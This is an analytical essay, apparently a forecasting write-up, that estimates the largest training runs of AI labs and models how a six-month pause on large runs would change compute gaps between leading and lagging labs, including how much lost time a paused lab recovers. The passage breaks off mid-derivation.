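OpenAI is within range of the largest run. Even the older list's estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is within a factor of eight of Grok 4, and the current estimate is more than three times as high. OpenAI has probably done larger runs since. As thezvi points out, its pretraining scores were flat up to GPT-5.2 but have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. Better methods may explain some of that, but more compute is probably part of it.

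The table is misleading for Google, because the last Gemini model with a numerical estimate is three years old. Google's chip count is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Even if Google used only a tenth of the lower figure for 90 days, at a poor 15% utilisation, the run would total about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. According to a guess in the forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Gemini 3 Pro took 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4, or roughly 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Google's largest run is therefore very probably within a factor of five of Grok 4.

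It is unclear whether Meta and Anthropic fall within the cutoff. Meta's figure is fairly reliable, but the lab was still training Behemoth when Epoch AI made the estimate, and Meta would fall outside if Grok 4 had taken 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 5.0 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 likely took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 2.5 to 10 times less than Grok 4. Anthropic's later disclosures about its models make the lower part of that range more plausible.

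The other three Chinese labs are probably outside. The estimate for Z.ai, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from test scores and looks too high. A run of that size would cost at least $43 million at the chip prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, but their figures imply that Z.ai spent about $27 million on all its final training runs over roughly the following year. Z.ai may have cut its spending, but the simpler explanation is that the run was smaller than estimated, which would put Z.ai further outside.

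ByteDance's distance from the largest run is less certain. The estimate for Doubao-pro is good, but the model is two years old, and ByteDance was the only Chinese company on Epoch AI's list of developers known to have enough hardware for large-scale training.

Chinese labs are short of chips, but a run with at least a tenth of Grok 4's training compute is still physically possible for them. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published by ChinaTalk, cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so the Huawei site has about 105,000,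 slightly more than the 100,000 in the calculation for Google. A Chinese lab that had the whole site to itself for three months could reach a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, but it could not use those chips for anything else during that time.

### When the best model is not the largest

For years, each new generation of GPT took around a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5, which came out only six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

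Until about September 2024, labs typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. New reinforcement-learning techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering, then made the later training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a lab cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, a lab that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match that performance with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because the data are limited and the reduction varies from test to test.

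OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and produced an even better model. That would have taken more experiments, training data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from rivals, so it did as much as it could with a smaller model. Although the training run was smaller, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

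In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, not only OpenAI's, took less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The largest models were often not the best. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any model before it, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, as Transformer reported.

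By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI probably had the least compute of the five leading American labs at the end of 2025. It still held the record for the largest training run because it chose to put an unusually large share of its compute into one model.

### Final runs and the rest of the research budget

Labs can make that choice because final runs take up so little of their research compute. Besides experiments, the rest goes on generating data and on models that never come out. Denain and Wu's figures are for 2024 for OpenAI and for slightly later periods for the two Chinese labs:

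| Lab | Research compute spending | Share on final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only 15 times as much on final runs. Comparing only the final runs would underestimate the difference in resources by more than half.

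One might expect a follower to devote a larger share of its spending to final runs, since it can skip experiments that the leader has already done. MiniMax's share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, though Denain and Wu consider that a lower bound. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

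Because these shares are low, a lab can greatly increase its largest run without buying more chips. If OpenAI had put half of its 2024 research compute into final runs, it could have made them about five times as large. A lab that is far behind can close much less of the gap this way. Even if Z.ai had stopped every experiment, it could have increased its final-run spending only about eightfold, and its later model GLM 4.5, at 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute.

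### What belongs to a run

Reinforcement learning used to take so little compute that leaving it out of an estimate made no difference. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would equal pretraining after eight months, and an outsider who counted only pretraining would count only half of the run's compute. Labs can't keep up that pace for long.

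Chip counts are a poor guide to the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time writing out attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, which suggests that the figure is hard to estimate. A hundred days on the same chips could mean very different numbers of FLOP, depending on how the lab divided the time between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

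It can also be unclear where one run ends and the next begins. According to figures IT之家 reported, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have practically the same pretraining score, but o1 is 15.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index. The two models may well share the same pretraining. If so, the compute used for it belongs in each model's total but should count only once in the lab's total.

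Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, is harder still. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, while training takes about six. A model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10²⁵ FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens, and training a second model of the same size on them takes another 3 × 10²⁵. Whether to count the compute used to generate the text is a matter of convention. Epoch AI asks whether the total should also include the compute used to train the model that wrote the text. If so, a small model could have a very large total, and a lagging lab that trained on a leader's outputs could be credited with some of the leader's compute.

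### Anthropic's figures

Little of this can be settled while labs keep their numbers private. When the evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers.

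A month later, the company was more open about training compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) confirmed that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. It added that many took considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. One would expect such overestimates if outsiders had been inferring compute from how good the models were.

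For example, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* puts Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, in the same range as Gemini 3 Pro, about 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic's disclosure, Vladimir Nesov, the reader who replied to backslashN, thought that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably taken less than 10²⁶. If Nesov is right, the earlier guess was at least double the actual figure. He thought Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 could still be above 10²⁶, so the size of Anthropic's largest run remains unknown.

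Reducing every other lab's estimate to match would be a mistake. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals but admits that it can't see their figures. Anthropic has an interest in believing this, but if it is true, the error is larger for Anthropic than for other labs.

A lab can therefore lead in capability while trailing in the size of its largest run. The Claude models that advanced the frontier on less than 10²⁶ FLOP each used at most a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, a model from the year before. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research, and better training methods come partly from experiments, which use a great deal of it. So a lab's total compute may now be a better guide to its strength than its largest run.

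### How fast the record and the budgets grow

The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months.

The interval is narrow because the estimate uses many years of data, and the rate over any short period is much less certain. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models had grown 4.4-fold a year since early 2022, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. Training compute grew about 24-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, or 3.9-fold a year.

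It is unclear whether the trend has continued. If the record had kept growing four- to sixfold a year after Grok 4, it would now be between 3.5 and 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly ten times Grok 4's compute. David Sacks's figure for leading models is only about 10²⁷. In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI didn't expect a new pretraining run of even that size before 2027, Transformer reported. Given GPT-5 and Anthropic's disclosure, slower growth looks more likely. A forecaster could reasonably take 10²⁷ FLOP as the current record, with a range from half to three times that. Every lab in the table that has done nothing larger since would then be another factor of two behind.

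Spending on compute is easier to follow. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's total compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The part for training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold, to at least $5.93 billion. Growth is uneven, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the entire first half.

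Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar also rises about 49% a year, although the gains come in spurts as new chips arrive. At that rate, a lab that triples its spending in a year gets about 4.5 times as much compute, and one that quadruples it gets about six times as much. Either increase would let a lab keep its largest run growing at roughly the historical rate if it kept putting the same share of its compute into that run. Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year, but most of its models still took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

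## Calculating what six months does to a tenfold gap

If training runs grow about fivefold a year, they grow by a factor of √5, or roughly 2.2, in six months. A lab that is 20 times behind when the leader pauses would be about nine times behind when the leader resumes, while a lab 30 times behind would still be more than ten times behind. The gap after the pause is harder to calculate because the leader may widen it again, and because training runs finish months apart and vary a lot in size.

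### The gap without a pause

The calculation needs four numbers:

- G, the compute gap at the start, in orders of magnitude
- g, the yearly growth of the leader's largest run, in orders of magnitude
- f, the yearly growth of the lagging lab's largest run, in the same unit
- P, the length of the pause in years, here 0.5

Growth in orders of magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly multiple, so a run size that grows 4.5-fold a year grows by log₁₀ 4.5 = 0.65 orders. After t years without a pause, the leader has gained gt orders and the lagging lab ft:

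gap after t years = G + gt − ft

Setting the gap to 1 and solving for t gives the date of catch-up:

years to tenfold = (G − 1) ÷ (f − g)

The numerator is the distance the lab still has to cover, and the denominator is the speed at which it covers that distance. If f is no larger than g, a lab that starts outside the range never enters it.

A hypothetical lab is 32 times behind the leader (G = 1.5), and its compute grows 6.3-fold a year (f = 0.8). The leader's compute grows at g = 0.65, close to the 4.6-fold yearly trend that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated. The lab must gain 0.5 orders of magnitude to narrow the gap to tenfold, and it gains 0.15 a year, so it needs 3.3 years.

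### If only the leader stops

While the leader stands still, the lagging lab closes the gap at its own full speed. By the end of the pause the gap is G − fP, so the lab is within tenfold if

G ≤ 1 + fP

A lab growing 4.5-fold a year grows about 2.1-fold during a six-month pause (fP is about 0.33), so it comes within tenfold of the leader only if it starts less than about 21 times behind. The lab in the illustration grows faster, which raises its limit to 25 times, but it starts 32 times behind and is still 12.6 times behind when the pause ends.

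Some labs within the limit would have caught up enough without a pause. At f = 0.8, a lab gains 0.075 orders of magnitude in six months on a leader that doesn't stop, which is enough if it starts less than 12 times behind. The pause therefore changes the outcome only for labs between 12 and 25 times behind. Its effect on the gap is always gP, the growth the leader gives up, however fast the other lab grows.

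Among the Chinese labs, the largest known runs of Z.ai and ByteDance were 14 and 20 times smaller than Grok 4's, so at this pace both could come within a factor of ten of it in six months. Alibaba could not, because its largest known run was 33 times smaller. But Grok 4's run is probably no longer the largest. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives an estimate of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice as many as for Grok 4. Z.ai's known run is 28 times smaller than Astra's and ByteDance's is 40 times smaller, so neither lab would come within a factor of ten unless it has trained something larger since.

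The error in estimating the starting gap can easily be larger than the effect of the pause. Even Epoch AI's "Confident" estimates can be off by about half an order of magnitude, while six months of growth amounts to only a third of one.

The formula also assumes that nobody else breaks the record during the pause, which is doubtful when only one lab stops. Suppose OpenAI halts with Astra at 10²⁷ FLOP, and xAI continues from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ at fivefold a year. After six months, xAI holds the record with a run of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about half what the record would have been without OpenAI's pause, a reduction equal to OpenAI's original twofold lead over xAI. If that lead were 20%, the pause would lower the record by a factor of only 1.2. The pause has its full effect only if every lab near the record stops.

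### If the leader resumes and regains nothing

Suppose the leader returns to its old pace but never makes up the lost time, so that every later run comes six months late. On any date after the pause, its largest run is gP orders smaller than it would have been, and the date of catch-up becomes

years to tenfold = (G − 1 − gP) ÷ (f − g)

In the illustration, catching up takes (0.5 − 0.325) ÷ 0.15, or about 1.2 years instead of 3.3. The six-month pause brings catch-up forward by more than two years.

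That looks like an arithmetic mistake, but it follows from how slowly the lab was catching up. It gains 0.15 orders a year on the leader, so the 0.325 orders that the leader gives up are worth more than two years of its progress. In general the date moves forward by gP ÷ (f − g), and the closer the two growth rates are, the larger that number gets. On a graph, the labs' growth would be two nearly parallel lines, and lowering one of them slightly moves the crossing point a long way. Here is the same lab, 32 times behind, with different growth rates:

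| Lagging lab's growth a year | Catch-up without a pause | Catch-up with the pause | Brought forward by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold (0.66 orders) | 50 years | 17.5 years | 32.5 years |
| 5-fold (0.70) | 10 years | 3.5 years | 6.5 years |
| 6.3-fold (0.80) | 3.3 years | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 10-fold (1.00) | 1.4 years | 0.5 years | 0.9 years |

The longer waits in this table aren't forecasts, because ten years of 4.5-fold annual growth would make the largest run about three million times bigger than today's, and something would surely have changed by then. But the pause removes 65% of the wait in every row, because that share, gP ÷ (G − 1), doesn't depend on the lagging lab's growth. A forecaster who is unsure of f can therefore trust the percentage much more than the number of years.

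Growth rates this close do occur. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, a difference of only 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. If run sizes followed spending, Anthropic would need eight years to gain a factor of ten on OpenAI, and a six-month halt by OpenAI alone would shorten that by almost two years.

Only labs that come within tenfold of the leader after the pause has ended get the full saving. A lab that starts 20 times behind and grows 6.3-fold a year would normally need two years to get that close, but with the pause it needs four and a half months. It saves 1.6 years, less than the full saving, because the leader has lost only four and a half months of growth by then.

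A lab that grows more slowly than the leader catches up only temporarily. For example, a lab that starts 16 times behind and grows 3.2-fold a year (0.5 orders of magnitude) finishes the pause nine times behind. The gap then widens by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and after about four months the lab is again more than ten times behind.

### If everyone above a threshold stops

A pause can instead apply to all labs, with a limit on how large a run anyone may do. Labs whose largest runs are already above the threshold can't improve on them, so the gaps between them stay as they are. A lab below it can continue, but only up to the threshold. At best, its compute gap will be

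smallest possible gap = log₁₀ (largest run ÷ threshold)

A lagging lab can get within tenfold of the largest training run during the pause only if the pause's compute threshold is at least a tenth of that run. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lab needs a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP allows that, while 10²⁵ rules it out for every lab.

| Largest run (FLOP) | Closest a lab can get under a 10²⁵ threshold | Closest under a 10²⁶ threshold |
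|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 50 times behind | 5 times behind |
| Just under 10²⁷ (GPT-6 Astra) | Almost 100 times | Just under 10 times |
| 4 × 10²⁷ (four times Astra) | 400 times | 40 times |

However fast it grows, a lab that starts more than tenfold behind the leader can come within tenfold during the pause only if the threshold is above a tenth of the record. Above that level, labs less than about 21 times behind come within tenfold, the same result as if only the leader had stopped. Raising the threshold further brings no more labs within tenfold, though it allows those already there to get closer to the leader.

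With Astra as the record, a threshold of 10²⁶ is almost exactly a tenth of Astra's training compute. A lab could come within tenfold of Astra only by training right up to the limit, and if Astra's true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁷ instead of just under 10²⁷, no lab could. Outsiders can't estimate training compute nearly that precisely, so anyone drafting a pause at 10²⁶ today couldn't know whether it would let lagging labs catch up.

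A low threshold also makes the labs nearest to catching up wait while labs further back gain on them. With Grok 4 as the record and a threshold of 10²⁵, ByteDance stays 20 times behind because its run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold. DeepSeek's largest known run is 4 × 10²⁴, so it can keep growing, and at fivefold a year it goes from 125 times behind to 56 in six months.

A six-month pause that stops both labs delays catch-up for a fast-growing lab above the threshold. Suppose a lab is 16 times behind a record of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and both it and the leader grow at the rates in the illustration. The lab would normally come within tenfold of the record in 16 months. If a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stops both labs for six months and they then resume their earlier growth, it takes 22 months. If only the leader paused, the lab would come within tenfold in about three months.

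### If the leader regains some or all of the lost ground

The leader may do better than carry on where it stopped. If it used the pause to install chips and prepare a larger run, its first run afterwards could be as big as the one it would have reached by then anyway. Recovery is the share of the lost progress that it wins back, from 0 to 1. Once the leader has done so, the gap is

gap after t years = G − (1 − recovery) × gP + (g − f)t

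If the leader recovers none of what it lost in the pause, the lab that starts 32 times behind needs the 1.2 years calculated above. It needs 2.25 years if the leader recovers half, and 3.3 years if the leader recovers everything, the same as with no pause.

If a lab grows exactly as fast as the leader, whether it stays within range depends on how much of its lost growth the leader recovers after the pause. At 4.5-fold growth, a lab that starts 20 times behind is 9.4 times behind when the pause ends, and it stays within tenfold only if the leader regains less than about 7% of what it lost. That limit is 46% for a lab that started 15 times behind and 76% for one that started 12 times behind. Most of the labs that a pause brings into range therefore have an insecure position, and a moderately successful restart by the leader puts many of them out of range again.

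With full recovery, the lab that started 20 times behind comes within tenfold during the pause but is out of range again on the closing date, if the leader has finished its next big run by then. GPT-6 Astra trained for 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). If a pause ends on 30 June and the leader starts a run of that length the same day, the run will finish between late September and late October. A question that closes on 31 August would therefore still, in effect, be measuring the pause.

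### Records come in steps

All of these formulas treat the largest run as something that grows a little every day. In reality it stays the same for months and then jumps. The following are successive records, using Epoch AI's estimates for the first four:

| Record | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Increase | Time since the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | | |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 times | 9 months |
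| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.2 times | 14 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 times | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Just under 10²⁷ | About 2 times | 14 months |

No model released in 2024 is known to have broken the training compute record held by Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The highest estimate for that year on Epoch AI's list is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. If Google had stopped all large training from January to June 2024, the record would have been the same throughout the year. The next record came from xAI, whose largest run until then was smaller than Google's.

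Labs need time to build the data centres for each jump in training compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of the chips then in common use. Transformer reported that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year and needed most of them for its users and experiments. Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 newer chips, according to its president, Greg Brockman, quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, expects the next run to use 400,000, though Infobae notes that he gave no date. With the same chips, efficiency and training time as Astra, that would be a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

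Suppose the leader pauses from January to June and was due to finish that fourfold larger run on 1 October. The pause doesn't affect the record until that date. If the leader makes up none of the lost time, the run finishes on 1 April instead, and for those six months the gap is a quarter of what it would have been. A lab with a run of 2 × 10²⁶ stays five times behind Astra until April, when it falls 20 times behind, instead of doing so in October.

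If the run had been due on 1 June, a six-month pause would delay it to 1 December, and the record on 31 December would be the same as without the pause. Assuming the leader never makes up the delay, the pause changes the record on the closing date only if a record run would otherwise have finished in the six months before that date.

The smooth formula is still right on average. If the leader sets a fivefold record once a year and each one comes six months late, the record is 0.7 orders of magnitude lower for half of the time and unchanged for the other half. The average reduction is 0.35 orders, the same as gP. With rarer jumps, the reduction is larger but applies for less of the time. For example, a hundredfold larger model every three years also requires roughly fivefold growth a year, but a six-month delay would lower the record by a factor of 100 for one-sixth of the time.

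Lagging labs also grow in steps, so the 21-fold limit is not exact. Suppose each lab completes a new largest run once a year, five times the size of its last. In any six months, it has an even chance of finishing one. A lab that does can come within tenfold of a paused leader from as far as 50 times behind, while a lab that doesn't will stay outside that range even if it starts only 11 times behind.

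Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on that trend the longest would reach this limit around 2027. A lab whose runs last nine months can't start and finish one within a six-month pause, so it could catch up during the pause only with a run that was already under way when the pause began. Knowing which labs had such runs in progress would therefore help a forecaster more than knowing the labs' average growth.

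### The main case at the current growth rate

The calculations so far assume that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's current estimate is fivefold, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. At that rate, six months of growth is 0.35 orders of magnitude, a factor of 2.2. If the leader stands still for those six months, a lab can start up to 22 times behind and still get within tenfold, compared with 21 times at the earlier rate. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year, this limit ranges only from 20 to 24 times.

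Growth may be slower. The records in the table above grew about threefold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which would put the limit at 17 times, although labs may have done larger runs that they haven't disclosed. If training times stop lengthening and labs don't make up for it with more chips, fivefold growth becomes about 3.6-fold, and the limit is 19 times. "About 20 times behind" is close enough for most purposes.

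The date of lasting catch-up is far less stable. For the lab that starts 32 times behind and grows 6.3-fold a year, the wait without a pause is 3.3 years if the leader grows 4.5-fold a year and 5 years if the leader grows fivefold. Across Epoch AI's interval, the wait ranges from 2.5 to 23 years without a pause, and from one to five years with a pause from which the leader regains nothing.

The limits in the table apply if the lagging lab grows as fast as the leader, and the dates are for the lab that starts 32 times behind. The threshold row uses a largest run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

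| Case | Rule for coming within tenfold | Growth of 4.5-fold a year | Growth of fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | After (G − 1) ÷ (f − g) years | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| Only the leader stops, judged as the pause ends | G at most 1 + fP | Up to 21 times behind | Up to 22 times behind |
| Leader resumes, regains nothing | After (G − 1 − gP) ÷ (f − g) years | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Everyone above a threshold stops | Threshold at least a tenth of the largest run, and G at most 1 + fP | 10²⁶: up to 21 times behind; 10²⁵: no lab | 10²⁶: up to 22 times behind; 10²⁵: no lab |
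| Leader regains everything | During the pause, as when only the leader stops; later, as with no pause | 3.3 years | 5 years |

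## How much lost time a paused lab recovers

A leading lab that stops large training runs for six months will probably regain most of the lost compute with its first big run afterwards. How much of the lost capability it regains is harder to say, and estimates from the available models range from less than half to nearly all. The lab that starts 32 times behind would wait about two years longer to catch up if the leader regained everything than if it regained nothing.

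### What continues during a pause

Labs order chips and start building data centres long before they need them, so new machines keep arriving while a large training run is paused. If a lab's compute quadruples every year, it has twice as much at the end of a six-month pause as at the start.

A paused lab can't save unused chip time for later, but large training runs take such a small share of its compute that it can easily make up the lost training. In 2024, final training runs accounted for slightly less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute. If OpenAI had spread that spending evenly over the year but skipped all final training runs from January to June, it could still have done the same amount of final training by the end of the year by raising the share spent on it to about a fifth in the second half. To make room, it would have moved some of its experiments from the second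 half to the first.

A paused lab's staff can keep testing methods on small models and preparing the next big run, but they can only find out what goes wrong in a run of that size by doing one.

### The value of a later start

Waiting has some value in itself, because the same money buys better training later. Epoch AI used this to work out how long a training run can sensibly last. Suppose a lab has to finish a model by a fixed date, T, and that it buys its chips and settles on its methods on the day it starts, S. If the training a dollar buys improves at a continuous rate g, the lab gets

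training per dollar ∝ (T − S) × e^(gS)

A lab that starts a training run a day later loses a day of training, but each remaining day is more productive. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/g, where g is the rate at which productivity grows as the start is delayed. A lab that planned a longer run would do better to start later.

Epoch AI estimates that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and training methods threefold. The natural logarithms are 0.30 and 1.10, so g is 1.40 and the longest worthwhile run is 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months. The confidence interval is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because nobody knows precisely how fast methods improve. The chip estimate matters less, since using the 49% a year that Epoch AI gives elsewhere for chip performance per dollar only lowers the limit to about eight months.

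The same formula shows how much a lab would lose if it were forced to wait. The table assumes a lab with a fixed budget and one year until its deadline. The last column counts better methods as extra compute.

| Start of the run | Length | FLOP | FLOP adjusted for better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 12 months | 100% | 100% |
| After 3.4 months | 8.6 months | 78% | 107% |
| After 6 months | 6 months | 58% | 101% |
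| After 9 months | 3 months | 31% | 71% |

A lab that loses the first six months uses 42% less compute than planned but still gets a model about as good as the one it intended to train.

That is an extreme case, because real runs are shorter than a year and real budgets grow. A lab whose runs take three or four months can do a full-length run after the pause, on more chips than it had before. The table is also based on the assumption that methods keep improving at the usual pace while the lab waits. Its results depend mostly on this assumption, because nearly four-fifths of g comes from methods.

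Evidence also suggests that labs don't plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the argument on 95 training runs. Labs that timed their runs to get the most for their money should have used recent chips, but the chips were on average two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computing a dollar bought. Shorter runs didn't use better hardware either, though they should have if labs were trading off run length against hardware quality.

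Researchers from the open research group EleutherAI said in correspondence that they don't think much about delaying training to wait for better chips, partly because big improvements in hardware are hard to predict. New chips appear every year or two, so a six-month wait can bring a new generation or nothing. Epoch AI's formula gives chips no value after the deadline, which exaggerates the cost of buying them shortly before it, because a lab keeps its chips when a run ends.

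The limit on run length has held up better than the reasoning behind it. The longest run in the data lasted six months. That exceeds only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months, which also accounted for growing budgets.

This weakens the case for recovery less than it might seem. The data mostly describe small runs from before 2023, and the "large" ones are those above 10²⁰ FLOP, about one five-millionth of Grok 4's training compute. More importantly, a lab that wouldn't choose to wait for better chips can still benefit from them if it has to wait. But the study is a good reason not to count on better hardware to recover lost time in a pause as short as six months. Epoch AI now thinks labs can add new chips in the middle of a run, with some engineering effort, and a lab that can do that gains less from starting late.

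### Old rate or old path

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple pictures of what happens when a lab resumes. In one, progress continues at the old rate from where it stopped, so a six-month pause leaves the lab permanently six months late. In the other, progress follows an underlying path, and the lab jumps ahead to where it would have been without the pause. The author thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't claim to know where.

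A paused lab may catch up to where it would have been without the pause, because much of what improves a model comes from outside the paused run. During the pause, chips get cheaper, other people publish methods, and the lab continues its own experiments. A leading lab that had planned a record-sized run for January and a larger one for July could skip the first and still do the second.

The argument that a paused lab would resume progress only at its old rate is that labs learn by doing. The author argues that a 10²⁸ FLOP run would go better if the lab had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. Some methods also only become worthwhile at larger scales, so a lab can't discover them with small experiments. Better models also speed up further progress by bringing in revenue, investment, talented staff and useful data, and by helping with the research. A lab that pauses loses some of this learning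 and some of these benefits, so the author considers a full return to the old path unrealistic.

One way to decide between the two pictures is to ask how good a model of GPT-4's size would have been if built with 2018 methods. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and a paused lab with enough chips can return to where it would have been without the pause. If it would have been much worse, methods matter more, and the lab can recover the lost time only if its methods kept improving during the pause.

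History doesn't help much. A good comparison would be a technology whose equivalent of training compute grew steadily until an outside event stopped that growth for a while. The author doubts one exists.

After a pause of only six months, a lab's training compute seems more likely to return to its old growth path than to stay behind it. If compute grows fivefold a year, skipping six months means the next run has to be 2.2 times larger than the lab would otherwise have attempted in one go. xAI made a much harder jump with Grok 3, a run nine times as large as the previous record, so a lab that has the chips can evidently make a big jump.

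A paused lab is also unlikely to lose the funding for those chips in six months. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November, its shares closed 15.9% higher, WPXI reported. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so the rise isn't clear evidence of how investors viewed the delay, but they didn't panic.

It is more doubtful that a paused lab would recover lost time in capability, because the help labs get from their own models has become important. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI assistance explained much of the increase. A lab that postpones its next model also postpones the help that model would have given. AI Impacts included this in a list of feedback loops in 2023, when it was not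 obviously the biggest, but it may be now.

### Repeating the plan a year late

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that can be used to calculate how much lost time a paused lab recovers. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and how late AI progress arrives. In the model, a lab divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. Compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does with it.

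Suppose the lab starts with 100 units of compute and had planned to put half of them, 50 units, into capability research. It spends a year on safety research instead. By then it has 400 units, and 50 units are only an eighth of that. So the lab can repeat its original plan with an eighth of its compute in place of a half. This stays true at every later stage, because both the old plan and the new supply grow at the same rate:

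x₀ e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

Here K is the lab's compute, G its growth rate, x₀ the original research share, τ the length of the wait and u the time since the plan began. With a six-month wait, the research share falls from a half to a quarter.

A lab that moves its whole schedule back by a year recovers none of the lost time. At any date, its largest training run is the one it would have done a year earlier. The delay leaves it with spare compute, which goes to safety research under Gan's policy. In one version of the policy, customers get nothing until the whole programme ends at month 30. A company with competitors would be strongly tempted to use the spare compute to catch up with its old schedule.

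Gan's equations also show what would happen then, although Gan doesn't do this calculation. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. It also depends on how good the lab's current AI is. If a lab pauses capability research for six months and then puts its usual half of all compute into it, a milestone planned for month t₀ arrives in month t, where

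2^(t/12) = 2^(6/12) + 2^(t₀/12) − 1

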